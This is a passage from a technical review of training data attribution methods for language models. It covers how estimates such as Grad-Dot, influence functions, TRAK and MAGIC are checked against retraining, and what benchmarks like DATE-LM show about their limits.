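Their standard of comparison is further training from the final weights, once on all the data and once without the example. Researchers subtract one result from the other and average the differences over several data orders. The subtraction removes the effect of the extra training itself, which may have distorted Koh and Liang's check on a neural network.

Further training can't replace retraining, though. If the model learned a fact from a document early in training and now recalls it reliably, leaving that document out of further training may change almost nothing, even if the model would never have learned the fact without it.

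Wei and colleagues show mathematically that several attribution formulas approximate further training. If one ignores the curvature of the loss, the estimate is proportional to the dot product of the two gradients, ∇m · ∇Lᵢ, which is called Grad-Dot. Including the curvature gives the inverse-Hessian formula. In their experiments, which averaged over 100 data orders, Grad-Dot agreed well with the results of a little further training on small tabular datasets, but the agreement faded as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never matched further training as closely as Grad-Dot did at its best. Agreement was much lower for an image classifier and for BERT, an early language model and the largest model they tested.

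Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, use an even shorter test. They take one gradient step on the top-ranked training texts and measure how much the probability of the model's output changes. To check that this can stand in for retraining, they retrained a small model of literature from scratch without the top-ranked texts. The loss on the outputs rose more than it did after removing texts chosen by other methods. But they checked only four outputs, too few to show how well the two tests agree in general.

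### Small checks and large uses

Calculated attribution is most useful for models that are too expensive to retrain, but nobody can check its estimates for those models against retraining. Researchers therefore test a method on small models or fine-tuning runs, then apply it to larger models, assuming it still works. TrackStar, for instance, was designed for pretraining data, but Quirke and colleagues note that the original paper reported no linear datamodeling score. Their own score for TrackStar, 0.184, comes from a fine-tuned GPT-2.

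Many of these checks use GPT-2, including the LoRIF experiment. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reuses public results from retraining GPT-2 on 100 random subsets of its fine-tuning data. Sharing results like this saves a lot of computation, but it creates a risk that researchers will gradually tailor their methods to one small model.

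Run-to-run variation lowers the correlation even on small models. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how to correct for this. Let λ be the variance caused by chance in training divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. If researchers average R runs for each subset, the correlation they can expect to measure is

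true correlation ÷ √(1 + λ/R).

For their CIFAR-10 classifier, λ was about 3.4. Even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset, and about 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, λ was about 0.4, and a perfect method would score about 0.85 with one run. The correction needs at least two runs per subset to estimate the noise. It can show whether a low score comes from poor estimates or from noisy retraining. Using it, Vary and colleagues could reproduce standard five-run scores with two to five times fewer runs.

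That saving is useful for small models, but a check would still be too expensive for frontier models. Training twice on each of 32 subsets takes 64 runs. For a model the size of Grok 4, with half of the data in each run, this would cost about $22 billion.

### Benchmarks that avoid most of the retraining

*DATE-LM* treats retraining tests as infeasible for larger language models and mostly judges attribution methods by how useful they are. Its benchmark covers models with up to 8 billion weights and has three tasks: choosing good training data, finding toxic examples, and finding the documents behind a fact. No method was best at every task, and simpler methods that don't use gradients were often as good or better at choosing data.

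In the toxicity task, the researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. They then made the task harder by adding conversations in which the assistant refuses a toxic request. On a scale where 1 is perfect, LESS, a gradient-based method, fell from 0.70 to 0.48 for one model with a billion weights. Wildguard, a classifier that only reads the text, went from 0.83 to 0.82. Since a program can do well without any information about the model, the task mainly tests whether a method can recognise toxic text. A high score is much weaker evidence that the method can find the text that made a model toxic.

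The fact-tracing results are a reason not to rely on checks with small models. Grad-Dot placed 47% of the supporting documents among its top 50 for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, but 23% for one with 8 billion. A variant that ignores gradient length improved slightly, from 58% to 63%. The benchmark could not run EK-FAC on the larger model.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) also argues for judging attribution by its usefulness, specifically for pretraining decisions. This makes sense for a developer choosing data for the next model. But the paper acknowledges that the examples that have influenced a model most so far may not be the best ones to train it on next. A method could therefore be useful for choosing data and still be wrong about what caused an existing behaviour.

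In its tests with invented facts, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and varied one property of the data at a time. As the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, EK-FAC's success at finding those documents fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's success almost to zero.

The researchers traced many of these failures to averaging over whole documents, which dilutes the signal from the tokens that state the fact, usually only a handful. The standard loss makes this worse because its gradient for each token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Once the model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1, and the tokens that state the fact contribute little to the gradient. Using a loss without this factor and scoring each document by its top ten tokens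 raised Grad-Dot's success from 1% to 100% in one setting.

Documents that state the same fact can substitute for one another, so a method that predicted leave-one-out retraining perfectly might give all 50 a score near zero and fail this benchmark. The researchers therefore also tested the new loss by retraining on a separate set of facts. When they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest, the model's accuracy fell by up to 40%, compared with 8% when TRAK used the standard loss. The new loss departs from the influence-function derivation, which uses the gradient of the training loss. Its better results suggest that the standard scores are a poor guide to the effect of removing whole groups of documents.

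### A retraining check on a 7-billion-weight model

Quirke and colleagues published a retraining check on a 7-billion-weight model, one of the largest models to have had one. The model came from the *Deep Ignorance* project, in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly from biology texts related to such threats. They used MAGIC to estimate how much each token contributed to the model's answers on the filtered version of WMDP-Bio. They then repeated the fine-tuning without the 10% of tokens with the highest estimated contributions, and again without a random 10%.

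Removing the high-scoring tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, and removing random ones raised it by 0.003. So MAGIC found tokens that mattered far more than average. The comparison doesn't show whether MAGIC predicted the size of the effect correctly, or whether a simpler way of choosing tokens, such as a list of technical terms, would have done as well. It also covers only fine-tuning, on a tiny fraction of the text used to pretrain a model of this size.
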